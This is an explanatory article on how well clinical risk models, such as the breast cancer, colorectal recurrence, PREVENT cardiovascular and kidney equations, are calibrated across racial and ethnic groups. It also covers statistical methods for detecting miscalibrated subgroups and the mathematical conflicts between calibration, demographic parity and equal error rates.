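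Curves and slopes need more data than ratios. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 validation studies in which a COVID-19 model was perfectly calibrated. Each study had 100 patients and about 43 events. Among patients with predicted risks below 5%, the curves still showed observed risks from about 0 to 30%. They calculated that it would take 182 events to estimate the model's E/O ratio reasonably precisely and 408 to do the same for its slope.

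A common rule of thumb is to have at least 100 events and 100 non-events, or 200 of each for a calibration curve. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a preference for more than 250 of each, to detect small but important errors. A study needs these numbers within each racial group whose calibration it assesses. Riley and colleagues regard such rules only as starting points, since precision also depends on how widely the predictions vary.

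A significance test is a poor substitute for a confidence interval. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a test can miss serious miscalibration in a small study and detect a trivial error in a very large one. A model could therefore fail the test in a large White group and pass it in a small Black group even though its miscalibration is worse in the Black group.

### Broad and fine racial categories

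When groups are small, researchers tend to combine them into broad categories, which can hide differences between the groups. Diabetes is nearly twice as common in Indian patients as in Chinese patients, but American records usually list both as "Asian". A model could match the average for Asian patients while underestimating diabetes in one of these groups and overestimating it in the other.

In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) studied 418,000 emergency visits to a Boston hospital. They compared four broad groups (White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian) with 26 finer ones, such as Korean, Cape Verdean and Salvadoran. They tested two existing warning scores and three models they trained themselves. The outcomes were hospital admission, death or transfer to intensive care, and a return visit within 72 hours.

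The researchers compared the three trained models' performance on three outcomes using four measures. In 9 of the 12 combinations, performance varied more among the fine groups within a broad category than between the broad categories. This remained true when they shrank the broad groups to the size of the fine ones, so small samples alone don't explain it.

The four measures, however, were the AUC, the false positive and false negative rates, and the area under another curve, none of which measures calibration. The area under that other curve depends heavily on how common the outcome is, so some of the variation reflects different event rates rather than different accuracy. The researchers report in an appendix that calibration error also varied significantly among the fine groups. They also found that the same symptoms and test results predicted outcomes differently in different fine groups,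 which is one of the conditions that produce miscalibration.

Finer categories can have too few events for a precise estimate. The Cuban group had 779 visits, and about 3% of all visits led to a return within 72 hours. At that rate, the group would have about 23 events, and the interval for its E/O ratio would run from 0.66 to 1.50 times the estimate. Most White and Black patients gave no finer category, so the researchers analysed them as separate groups.

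### Searching for miscalibrated subgroups

Checking more groups also produces more false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated model is tested in 26 independent groups with 95% intervals, the chance that at least one interval excludes 1 is 1 − 0.95^26, or 74%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests. With 26 groups, it widens the interval for a group with 100 events from 0.82–1.22 times the estimate to about 0.73–1.36 times.

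Researchers may not know in advance which groups to test. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, August 2026) proposes an "unfairness tree" that searches for them. To test age, for example, the algorithm orders patients from youngest to oldest and keeps two running totals, the share of all observed events and the share of all predicted events. If the model's proportional error is the same at every age, the totals rise together. The algorithm measures how far they diverge by the largest gap between them.

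The algorithm then shuffles the patients' predictions and outcomes 500 times for each characteristic, keeping each pair together, to see how large a gap chance would produce. If the strongest result passes a Bonferroni-adjusted threshold, the algorithm splits the patients where the gap is largest and repeats the search within each part. After several splits, it can isolate a group with a combination of characteristics that nobody had thought to check. Because the method compares shares, it detects errors that differ between patients and would not flag a model that overestimated everyone's risk by 20%.

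In simulations with 1,000 patients and no real miscalibration, the tree made a false split 4.8% of the time, close to the intended 5%. It detected large errors 94% of the time, but when the errors were smallest, it identified the responsible characteristics only 6% of the time.

Neher and Wolfson also tried the search on six models of death after a heart attack, using data on 30,510 of the 41,021 patients in a treatment trial. All six models were well calibrated overall, but one underestimated risk in 5,013 patients outside the United States who had waited longer for treatment and had no earlier cardiovascular disease. Many of the patterns reappeared in patients the researchers had held back from the search. But the search selects groups partly because their errors look large, so it tends to exaggerate those errors, and Neher and Wolfson call their estimates exploratory.

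In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) form groups in one set of patients and test them in another. They group patients who are similar in the characteristics that predict the outcome, without using race. They then check for errors within each group and for racial gaps in those errors. They label groups with too few patients as untested instead of passing them.

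One test used synthetic data generated from the records of a commercial care-management program, with the program's score converted into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The score predicted an average of 1.35 conditions per patient, and the data showed 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few among the sickest third and between 0.19 and 0.72 too many in four healthier groups. Overall, it underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.65 more than White patients'. Part of that gap arose because 49% of the Black patients' records fell in the sickest group, where the score was too low for both races. Correcting the score for sick patients of every race would reduce that part. It would not remove the rest, which was a gap between Black and White patients within the same group.

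*KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, July 2026) mainly measures whether groups have equal error rates, rather than calibration. It compares the share of patients the model flags in each group, separately for those with and without the disease, and reports the larger of the two gaps between groups. A model can be calibrated in both groups and still have such a gap, because a group with higher risks will usually have a larger share of its patients above any threshold. *KAISEN* also reports calibration but doesn't test it for significance.

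Its results, all from synthetic data, show that an audit that finds no significant gap can be misleading. The gap between age groups averaged 0.11 and was not significant for any of the 16 simulated diseases, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more. The gap between racial groups was larger than the gap by food insecurity (0.27 against 0.19) but was significant for fewer diseases (11 against 16), because the smallest racial group had only about nine patients with the disease.

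Roy and colleagues also divided predictions into ten ranges and found that the error in the worst range was about five times the average error. Some of that difference is probably due to chance. The median subgroup had 308 patients, or about 31 per range, and with 31 patients the observed rate will often differ from a correct prediction of 30% by 8 percentage points.

### When race is missing or wrong

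A hospital needs to know patients' race to check a model's calibration by race, even if the model doesn't use race. The end of federal race data collection in dialysis will therefore make these checks harder. Movva and colleagues describe race data in American health records as already often incorrect, incomplete or missing.

Random mistakes in recorded race make groups look more alike than they are. If the invented clinic's records put a random tenth of each group in the other, group A's E/O ratio would appear to be 0.83 instead of 0.80, and group B's 1.25 instead of 1.33. Mistakes that depend on a patient's health could shift the ratios in either direction. Leaving out patients with no recorded race can also distort the result if those patients see doctors less often and so have fewer recorded diagnoses.

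Siddique and colleagues developed an appraisal tool, CARE-CPM, to address concerns like these. Its ten questions supplement PROBAST, a standard checklist for bias in prediction studies, and apply whether or not a model uses race. Reviewers ask, for example, whether researchers recorded race consistently, whether missing data and follow-up differed by group, and whether each group had enough events for a separate check. They also ask how calibration compares between groups.

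The tool draws on few expert opinions. Its developers surveyed 21 experts and received nine replies, only one of them from someone who identified as a health equity expert, and a 14-member steering group then refined the questions. When they applied an early version to the Pooled Cohort Equations, the overall rating didn't change, because the risk of bias was already high under PROBAST alone, but the extra questions did identify specific problems. The developers of the equations had excluded people with missing data, and the small number of events among Black participants had probably made the equations for them less reliable. The E/O ratios also had no confidence intervals, so readers could not tell whether calibration really differed between Black and White patients.

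## How large is the miscalibration in models that omit race?

In published studies, the error ranges from almost nothing to nearly half of a group's risk. The largest errors are underestimates for Black patients. Race-blind models of advanced breast cancer, and of cardiovascular disease in young adults, predict only between half and two-thirds of the events in this group. Many other errors are much smaller. Some papers describe their model as accurate despite sizeable errors in particular groups, so readers need to check the conclusions against the figures for each group.

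### Advanced breast cancer

The Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, an American network of mammography registries, offers a calculator that estimates a woman's risk of advanced breast cancer (stage II or higher) over six years of regular screening. Doctors can use it to decide whether she needs a mammogram every year or every two years, and whether to add other imaging. Its inputs are age, menopausal status, family history, earlier benign biopsies, body mass index, breast density, and race and ethnicity. Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model*, refitted the model without race, using the records of 931,186 women aged 40 to 74. These were the results for women screened annually:

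| | Advanced cancers | E/O ratio without race | Published 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 192 | 0.61 | 0.53 to 0.70 |
| Other or multiple race | 22 | 0.82 | 0.70 to 0.99 |
| Hispanic | 48 | 0.97 | 0.82 to 1.20 |
| White | 736 | 1.08 | 0.91 to 1.34 |
| Asian | 72 | 1.28 | 1.05 to 1.66 |

Multiplying each group's ratio by its number of cancers gives the number the race-blind model predicted. The model predicted about 117 cancers in Black women, 75 fewer than occurred. It predicted about 59 too many in White women and 20 too many in Asian women. Because the White group is so large, its 59 extra predicted cancers are an error of only 8%.

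With race included, the E/O ratio is exactly 1.00 in every group, but it would be 1.00 however poorly the model worked on new patients. When a logistic regression includes a term for a group, fitting the model makes that group's predicted probabilities add up to its number of events. Kerlikowske and colleagues apparently calculated the ratios from the same data they had used to fit the model, so the totals had to match. They describe testing on held-out data only for the AUC.

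The race-blind ratios don't have to equal 1 within a group, so 0.61 measures how much a single formula misestimates Black women's risk in these data. The study doesn't show how close to 1 the race-aware model's ratios would be in women outside the study.

The published intervals for Black and Asian women roughly match what their event counts imply, but those for the other groups don't. With 22 cancers among women of other or multiple race, the interval should be about 0.54 to 1.25, so the apparent underestimation could easily be chance. With 736 cancers among White women, it should be about 1.00 to 1.16, much narrower than the published range. The errors were smaller among women screened every two years. In that group, the ratio was 0.74 for Black women and 1.10 for Asian women, and the interval for Asian women included 1.

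Removing race barely changed the overall AUC, which fell from 0.682 to 0.677, but it moved many Black women into a lower risk category. In the study, a risk counts as intermediate or high if it is in roughly the top quarter for all women, which means above about 0.38% over six years in either version of the model. Among annually screened Black women who did not develop advanced cancer, the median prediction fell below that threshold, from 0.44% to 0.27%. The share of all Black women above the threshold fell from 58.5% to 24.1%, and the share of Black women's advanced cancers that occurred in women above it fell from 75.3% to 47.5%. The corresponding share of Asian women's advanced cancers rose from 6.1% to 16.7%.

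The model ranked Black women by risk about equally well with race (AUC 0.653) and without it (0.656). Without race, it placed fewer of their cancers in the higher risk categories because it placed fewer Black women in those categories overall. Kerlikowske and colleagues conclude that the model should keep race, although they did not assess the harms of extra screening, such as false alarms and unnecessary biopsies.

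The absolute errors are small. For every 10,000 annual mammograms in Black women, about eight advanced cancers occurred and the race-blind model predicted five.

### The return of colorectal cancer

*Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* has fewer patients but a fairer comparison, because the researchers tested every model on patients they hadn't used to fit it. They studied 4,230 people who had surgery for colorectal cancer between 2008 and 2013 at Kaiser Permanente Southern California, a large insurer and hospital system. The models predicted whether the cancer would return within three years, a prediction that helps doctors decide how closely to monitor a patient.

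The researchers handled race in four ways. The race-blind model left it out. The race-aware model added race and allowed its effect to vary with the cancer's stage. An interaction model let the effect of every input vary by race, and a stratified approach fitted a separate model to each racial group.

The race-blind model looked well calibrated overall, with a calibration slope of 1.00. (The intercepts suggest that this is the slope of observed on predicted probability, not log odds.) Calibration was best for White patients and worst for Black patients, whose slope was 1.51, with an interval from 1.08 to 1.93. The model therefore overestimated risk for low-risk Black patients and underestimated it for high-risk Black patients. Adding race lowered their slope to 1.09.

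The more complex models did worse. The interaction model's slope was 0.83 overall and 0.58 for Asian and Pacific Islander patients, which means its predictions were too spread out. The stratified models had similar problems, and both approaches lowered the overall AUC from 0.75 to 0.73. Both had to estimate many weights from few events. Going by the rates below, only about 61 Asian and Pacific Islander patients and 76 Black patients had a recurrence, so even the improvement in the Black patients' slope is uncertain.

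The researchers then assumed that doctors would intensively monitor patients whose predicted risk was above 5%. A recurrence is "missed" if the patient's predicted risk was below that threshold. They also calculated net benefit, which counts the recurrences caught and subtracts a penalty for each patient flagged unnecessarily. At a 5% threshold, 19 unnecessary flags cancel out one recurrence caught. The net benefit figures below are percentages of the maximum possible in each group.

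| | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian or Pacific Islander |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,249 | 554 | 937 | 490 |
| Cancer returned within three years | 9.5% | 13.8% | 13.0% | 12.5% |
| Recurrences missed, race-blind | 3.1% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| Recurrences missed, race-aware | 7.9% | 7.0% | 9.2% | 1.6% |
| Net benefit, race-blind | 62.7 | 72.5 | 65.2 | 65.7 |
| Net benefit, race-aware | 60.4 | 70.9 | 66.2 | 67.5 |
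| Net benefit, monitoring everyone | 50.5 | 70.5 | 67.5 | 62.3 |

Adding race hardly changed the overall share of recurrences the model missed, which was 7.2% without race and 7.3% with it. But when each group's percentage is converted into a number of patients, the race-aware model missed about ten more recurrences in White patients and about ten fewer in everyone else.

The race-blind model also had the higher net benefit for Black patients, despite its poor calibration for them. With race added, the model caught about one more recurrence among Black patients but flagged about 47 more Black patients whose cancer did not return. In the net benefit calculation, those extra flags count as much as missing two or three recurrences. For Hispanic patients, monitoring everyone had a higher net benefit than using any of the four models. The net benefit figures have no confidence intervals, and the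 race-blind and race-aware models differ by only one to two points, so chance could account for the differences.

The paper concludes that including race made the model fairer on several measures, which is true of calibration and missed recurrences. But the share of patients flagged unnecessarily varied between groups by 17.8 percentage points when the model included race, compared with 5.6 points when it didn't. A reader who cared most about unnecessary monitoring would therefore consider the model without race fairer.

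### PREVENT and cardiovascular risk

The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations affect far more patients than either cancer model. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* reports that three major American guidelines now rely on them. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* (Reddy, Ancha and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 blood pressure guideline uses a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 7.5% as a threshold for starting medication.

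The base equation estimates the risk of heart attack, stroke or heart failure from age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, diabetes, smoking, kidney function and current medication. A full version can add long-term blood sugar, protein in the urine and an index of neighbourhood deprivation. Sadiya Khan, one of the developers, acknowledged in Northwestern University's *New Tool Predicts Cardiovascular Disease Risk More Accurately* (2025) that leaving out race had raised concern that the model might underestimate risk in people more likely to experience racism.

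#### Northern California

Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) tested the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations on 361,778 primary care patients in Northern California and found that they "accurately predicted" events across diverse Asian and Hispanic populations. The results for individual groups were more mixed. The researchers sorted patients into ten bands of predicted risk and fitted a straight line to observed rates against predicted rates, so a slope below 1 generally indicates overestimation. For all cardiovascular disease, the slope was 1.02 for Hispanic patients, 0.84 for Asian patients, 1.16 for Black patients and 1.18 for White patients. Among Asian patients, it ranged from 0.73 for Chinese patients to 0.99 for Asian Indian patients.

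The paper also reports a ratio of predicted to observed risk of 1.54 for Chinese patients, which is a large error for an equation described as accurate. But part of the error probably arises because the equations predict risk over ten years, while the observed rates appear to be simple percentages of patients who had an event during an average follow-up of 8.1 years. For example, 2,249 of 40,897 Hispanic patients had an event, which gives the 5.5% that the paper compares with a ten-year prediction of 5.8%.

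Assuming events occur at a steady pace, a rough correction for Chinese patients' average follow-up of 8.4 years would lower their ratio from 1.54 to about 1.29. Hispanic patients averaged 7.7 years, so their ratio would fall from 1.05 to about 0.81. The model could therefore underestimate Hispanic patients' risk by about a fifth, even though their uncorrected ratio is close to 1.

Missing data are another weakness. Yan and colleagues excluded 339,715 of 754,584 otherwise eligible patients because at least one input was missing, and those patients may have had different risks from those included.

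Filipino and Mexican patients in the study had similar ages, blood pressure, cholesterol, kidney function and rates of diabetes. Yet the race-blind equations predicted risk well for Mexican patients (a slope of 1.01) and overestimated it for Filipino patients (0.77), so the difference came from something that was not among the inputs.

Reddy and colleagues later cite the study as showing good ranking and calibration, "with marginally better performance in Asian and Hispanic subpopulations." Ranking was slightly better in those groups, and calibration was good for Hispanic patients, but this summary omits that the equations overestimated risk for most Asian groups.

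#### Southern California

Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, studied 542,848 Kaiser Permanente members and also reported good overall calibration. They too divided predicted risk by observed risk, but they used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate observed risk over the full ten years, which avoids the mismatch in the earlier study. The base equation's ratio was 1.18 for Asian adults, 0.86 for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander adults and 0.84 for White adults. Within the Asian group, it ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese to 1.39 for Korean adults. The ratio for Chinese adults was 1.29, the same as the rough correction gives for Northern California.

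The full equation increased the difference between Asian and White adults. The Asian ratio was 1.40 times the White ratio under the base equation and 1.52 times under the full one. The extra inputs reduced predictions for everyone, which happened to cancel the overestimation in Asian adults and bring their ratio to 0.96, but also lowered the ratio to 0.63 for White adults and 0.74 for Pacific Islander adults.

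Missing data may explain some of the underestimation. About 30% of patients had no smoking status, and the researchers counted them as non-smokers. Most patients also lacked the blood sugar and urine results that the full equation can use. In Au and colleagues' data, these results were missing less often for Asian adults than for White adults (70% versus 76% for blood sugar), although they suggest the opposite.

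That study included no Black or Hispanic patients. In *PREVENT Equations in Young Adults*, Gauen, Petito and colleagues (2026) tested the equations in the same health system on 161,202 people aged 30 to 39, including 14,333 Black adults. The ratio of predicted to observed risk was 0.54 for Black adults (interval 0.48 to 0.65) and between 0.96 and 1.07 for the other groups. Adding neighbourhood deprivation raised the ratio for Black adults only to 0.55. Gauen and colleagues classify the calibration as unfair.

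The table gathers the results for all cardiovascular disease. A value of 1 is ideal in every row, but overestimation lowers the slopes and raises the ratios.

| | Measure | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, ages 30–79 | Slope | 0.84 | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.18 |
| Au and colleagues, base equation, ages 30–79 | Predicted/observed | 1.18 | not studied | not studied | 0.84 |
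| Au and colleagues, full equation, ages 30–79 | Predicted/observed | 0.96 | not studied | not studied | 0.63 |
| Gauen and colleagues, base equation, ages 30–39 | Predicted/observed | 0.96 (with Pacific Islander) | 0.54 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

#### Veterans, and a rival explanation

The largest test of PREVENT covers 2.5 million American veterans, 94% of them men. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT risk score for cardiovascular risk* (Mathew, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reported an overall slope of 1.09 and described the slopes as similar across racial and ethnic groups. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (Harris, Bilker and Hennessy, 2026) gave the slope for Black veterans as 1.29 and interpreted the same study as evidence of persistent underestimation.

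Harris and colleagues interpret a study from Duke University's health system in North Carolina the same way. *Performance of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk in Electronic Health Record-Based Clinical Practice* (Hong, Niu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the equations reliably identify and rank patients by risk, but Harris and colleagues point out that predictions for Black patients fell well below observed rates. The underestimation was greater when Hong and colleagues included patients with incomplete records and filled the gaps with typical values, which can make a sick patient look healthier.

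Harris and colleagues suspect that part of the racial pattern comes from how PREVENT handles other causes of death. The equations allow for the chance that a patient dies of something else before having a heart attack, but they treat cancer, overdose, suicide and injury as a single category, even though the mix of these causes differs between populations. Harris and colleagues expect the equations to underestimate cardiovascular risk where overdose, suicide and injury are unusually common compared with cancer. They add that validation studies using the Kaplan–Meier method, which ignores deaths from other causes, may exaggerate the underestimation.

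They offer the first idea as a hypothesis and have not tested it. The effect could also run the other way, because more deaths from other causes leave fewer people alive to have a heart attack, which on its own would make a model overestimate risk. Kaplan–Meier is known to overstate risk when people die of other causes, but this error is probably too small to explain the worst results. If 10% of a group died of other causes steadily over ten years, the method would overstate a low cardiovascular risk by only about 5%. Such deaths are much rarer among people in their thirties, the age group in which the ratio for Black adults was 0.54. The veterans study used a method that accounts for competing deaths and still found a steeper slope for Black veterans.

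PREVENT improves on its predecessor, the Pooled Cohort Equations, which used race and still overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group that Yan and colleagues examined. In the veterans study, the older equations had a slope of 0.51 for heart attack and stroke, against 1.15 for PREVENT. A race-blind model can therefore be better calibrated than a race-aware one if the race-aware model has other faults. This comparison cannot show how much accuracy PREVENT loses by omitting race, because the two sets of equations differ in many other ways. Measuring that loss would require refitting PREVENT to the same data with race included.

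### Kidney function

The 2021 kidney equation estimates filtration rate, the volume of blood the kidneys clear each minute. Doctors can measure this rate directly by injecting a substance that only the kidneys remove and tracking how fast it disappears. This takes hours, so they usually estimate the rate from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Checking the estimate against a direct measurement avoids a problem with heart attacks and cancers, whose recorded rates depend partly on who gets diagnosed.

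Reddy and colleagues say that the old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function because its race factor raised their estimates by about 16%, and that the new equation is more accurate. But *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* cites studies in which equations that omitted race underestimated kidney function by different amounts in Black and White patients. Both can be true if the old equation's estimates for Black patients were too high and the new equation's are too low.

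Suppose that, at the same age, sex and creatinine level, the true filtration rate is 58 for White patients and 62 for Black patients, a difference of 7%. An equation without race that gives 59 for both groups is 1 too high for White patients and 3 too low for Black patients. If the old equation correctly gave 58 for White patients, its race factor would have raised the estimate for Black patients to about 67, which is 5 too high. In this invented case, removing race reduces the error for Black patients but turns an overestimate into an underestimate. It also moves their estimate from above 60 to below it, and doctors commonly treat a rate below 60 as a possible sign of kidney disease.

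The kidney equation's result is also an input to PREVENT. If the equation underestimates filtration in Black patients, their kidneys look worse than they are, which raises their predicted cardiovascular risk. That error would partly offset PREVENT's underestimation of their risk, so it cannot be the cause of the underestimation.

### What separates large errors from small ones

A group's ratio in a new hospital combines an error shared by all groups with one specific to that group. Dividing it by another group's ratio removes the shared error. For Black and White women screened annually for breast cancer, the result is 0.61 divided by 1.08, or 0.56. PREVENT also gives 0.56 for Black and White adults in their thirties. But in Northern California, the slopes for Black and White patients of all ages were almost identical, at 1.16 and 1.18. The equations appear to underestimate risk for both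 groups there, so knowing a patient's race would do little to correct that error.

The group-specific part of the miscalibration depends mainly on how much of the difference in risk the other inputs capture. Advanced breast cancer appeared after 0.083% of Black women's annual mammograms and 0.040% of White women's. The race-blind model predicted 0.051% for Black women and 0.044% for White women, capturing only about a sixth of the difference, because age, breast density and its other inputs carry little information about why Black women have more advanced cancers. Most of the relative error was in the predictions for Black women because they had only 9% of the annual mammograms.

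PREVENT's inputs capture more of the difference in risk between Black and White patients, at least in older patients. Reddy and colleagues note that it still assigns higher risks to Black adults, because they more often have conditions such as high blood pressure. Among adults in their thirties, differences in the inputs have opposing effects on predicted risk. Black participants in the study by Gauen and colleagues had higher blood pressure, more diabetes and lower estimated kidney function than White participants, but they also smoked less, had lower cholesterol and were more often women, all of which lower the prediction.

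The number of events per year of follow-up suggests a ten-year risk of about 2% for Black participants and 1.1% for White participants. Multiplying these risks by the published ratios gives an average PREVENT prediction of roughly 1% for each group, even though Black participants had nearly twice the rate of cardiovascular disease.

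## Should every group receive the same average predicted risk?

If groups have different event rates, a model that gives every group the same average predicted risk must get at least one group's risk wrong, as PREVENT does for Black adults in their thirties. Equal average predictions are easier to defend when the groups' recorded event rates differ but their true rates may be the same.

### Equal averages and equal decisions

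Demographic parity has several versions, and a model can meet one, such as equal average predicted risk, while failing another, such as equal treatment rates. Suppose a model predicts a 7% risk for everyone in group A, but predicts 2% for half of group B and 12% for the other half. The average is 7% in both groups. A clinic that treats patients above 7.5% would treat nobody in group A and half of group B.

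A clinic can also treat the same share of two groups whose average predicted risks differ. Suppose one in five people in each group is above the threshold, with a predicted risk of 10% in group A and 20% in group B, and everyone else has a predicted risk of 2%. The clinic would treat 20% of each group, although the average predicted risk is 3.6% in group A and 5.6% in group B.

The strictest version requires the distribution of predictions to be the same in each group. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* (Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah, 2020) calls this "threshold-free" parity because the same share of each group will fall above any threshold a clinic might choose.

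A clinic can equalise treatment rates without changing any predictions, by using a different threshold for each group. The predictions can then stay calibrated, but two patients with the same risk may get different treatment. Equalising average predicted risk means changing the predictions. No version of parity ensures that the clinic treats the right people. For example, a clinic that treated the riskiest 20% of group A and a random 20% of group B would have equal treatment rates.

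### Why equal averages conflict with calibration

If a model is calibrated within a group, the group's predictions add up to its number of events. Dividing both by the number of patients gives:

average prediction in the group = event rate in the group

If a model is calibrated within each group, the predicted risks in a group add up to its expected number of events, so two groups can have the same average prediction only if they have the same event rate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) use this sum in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* to prove a related conflict. Unless event rates are equal or prediction is perfect, a calibrated model can't give both groups the same average score among people who have the event and also among people who don't.

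In the earlier two-group example, the event rates were 6.25% in group A and 12% in group B. Giving both groups an average predicted risk of 7.4%, the overall event rate, would worsen group A's E/O ratio from 1.13 to 1.18 and group B's from 0.73 to 0.62.

Equalizing the groups' average predicted risks would also be hard without using race. The blind model's only input is blood pressure, and high blood pressure is more common in group B. The averages can match only if the model ignores blood pressure and gives everyone 7.4%. This is an extreme case of an objection Xu and colleagues report, that parity can make a model worse for every group by stopping it from using relevant clinical characteristics.

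A developer who wanted to keep blood pressure in the model would have to adjust the predictions by race. Scaling each group's true risks to an average of 7.4% would turn group A's 5% and 10% into 5.9% and 11.8%, and group B's 8% and 16% into 4.9% and 9.9%. A group B patient with normal blood pressure and a true risk of 8% would then rank below a group A patient with a true risk of 5%.

Parity does little harm when the groups' event rates are close, and it can improve calibration. In the variant of the example where group B's event rate was 6%, setting both groups' average predicted risk to the overall rate of 6.2% would improve group B's E/O ratio from 1.18 to 1.03 and group A's from 0.96 to 0.99.

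Pfohl and colleagues tested parity on real hospital and insurance records. They trained neural networks to predict outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay, or readmission within 30 days, and added a penalty that grew as the predictions for different groups diverged. They tried ten penalty strengths for each of 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient characteristic (race, sex or age). Penalising departures from demographic parity often made the model worse at ranking patients within each group, but sometimes had little effect. The effect on calibration also varied.

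In one case a group benefited, with the AUC for predicting Black patients' readmission to Stanford's hospitals rising from 0.66 to 0.69 at one penalty strength. Readmission rates there were similar across racial groups, at 5.8% for Black patients and 4.9% for White patients, so parity required only a small change in the averages. The improvement could also be due to chance, because the test data contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients.

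### Calibration and equal error rates

Another proposal would let average predictions differ but require the model to make errors equally often in each group. This became a public argument in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. It found that among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as White defendants to have a high-risk score. The program's maker, Northpointe, was also correct when it replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both races, and other researchers found the scores well calibrated.

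Kleinberg and colleagues explain why the two standards conflict. They consider three requirements:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People who don't have the event get the same average score in each group.
- People who do have the event get the same average score in each group.

They prove that a model can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal event rates. Write *p* for a group's event rate, *x* for the average score of its members who don't have the event, and *y* for the average score of those who do. Calibration makes the group's overall average equal to *p*:

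(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*

which rearranges to:

*x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, then either *p* is also the same, or *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. In the second case, everyone who has the event gets a score of 100% and everyone else gets 0%. An approximate version also holds. If a model nearly meets all three requirements, then either its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups have nearly equal event rates. The result applies equally to a doctor who estimates risks without a computer.

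In the two-group example, a race-aware model that gives every patient the correct rate for their race and blood pressure still fails the second and third requirements. Among people who stay healthy, the average score is 6.2% in group A and 11.8% in group B. Among those who have an event, the averages are 7.0% and 13.3%.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proves a related result for models that simply flag people as high-risk. It links four quantities within a group:

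- *p* is the event rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the event.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people with the event whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people without the event whom the model flags.

The four always satisfy this equation:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a model has a PPV of 20% and an FNR of 10% in both groups. With the event rates from the example, this is what happens to 4,000 patients from each group:

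| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate | 6.25% | 12% |
| Patients who have the event | 250 | 480 |
| Of these, flagged (90%) | 225 | 432 |
| Healthy patients flagged (four for each correct flag) | 900 | 1,728 |
| All healthy patients | 3,750 | 3,520 |
| False positive rate | 24% | 49% |

In both groups, one in five flagged people goes on to have the event, and the model misses the same share of events. Yet a healthy person in group B is twice as likely to be flagged. Group B has more events, so it has more correct flags, and there are four false flags for every correct one. Those false flags are also spread over fewer healthy people.

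Calibration doesn't guarantee equal PPVs either. If a clinic applied a 7.5% threshold to the calibrated race-aware model, 10% of the flagged patients in group A would have an event, compared with 12% in group B.

When event rates differ between groups and prediction is imperfect, the positive predictive value (PPV), false positive rate and false negative rate cannot all be equal across groups. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. Chouldechova calculates that lowering Black defendants' false positive rate to the White level, while keeping the PPVs equal, would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffended. She suggests that letting the PPVs differ may sometimes be better, which a court could do by using a different threshold for each group.

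She assumes that a flag leads to a harsher penalty, but in medicine it more often leads to a test or a drug. In *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey of responses to these theorems, Raghavan (2024) suggests that unequal error rates may be less troubling when the flagged person gets help instead of punishment.

Researchers also disagree about whether unequal error rates show unfairness. Corbett-Davies and Goel, as summarised by Raghavan, object that these rates depend on people far from the threshold. If a clinic screens everyone whose predicted risk is above 1.5%, and many people with a 30% risk move into the area, the clinic's error rates for their group will change even though it treats each person as before. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further and argues that only calibration bears on fairness.

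The legal scholar Deborah Hellman replies that calibration concerns what to believe, whereas fairness concerns what to do. She recommends comparing the ratio of false positives to false negatives, because it shows how a decision-maker weighs one mistake against the other. In the table, that ratio is 36 to 1 in both groups (900 to 25 and 1,728 to 48). Her measure therefore gives no sign that the groups are treated differently, even though their false positive rates are 24% and 49%.

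### Diabetes screening in the United States

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues worked out what these requirements would mean for diabetes screening, using 2011 to 2018 data on people aged 18 to 70 from the national survey described earlier. Screening costs money and can mean time off work, so they assumed it was worthwhile only for people with a diabetes risk above 1.5%, a figure from earlier research.

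The researchers first counted the race-blind model's errors. Nearly 14% of all Asian patients could expect to benefit from screening but would be left out. About 9% of all White patients would be screened even though the expected costs outweighed the benefits. For these estimates, the researchers treated the race-aware model's predictions as the true risks. That is reasonable for the broad groups, where those predictions matched observed rates, but not necessarily for the smaller groups within them.

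With the race-aware model and a single 1.5% threshold, a clinic would screen 93% of Asian patients, 90% of Hispanic patients, 88% of Black patients and 76% of White patients. That is about 85% of everyone. Screening 85% of each group would require separate thresholds, and so would missing the same share of diabetes cases in each group:

| | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|
| Screened at a 1.5% threshold | 93% | 76% |
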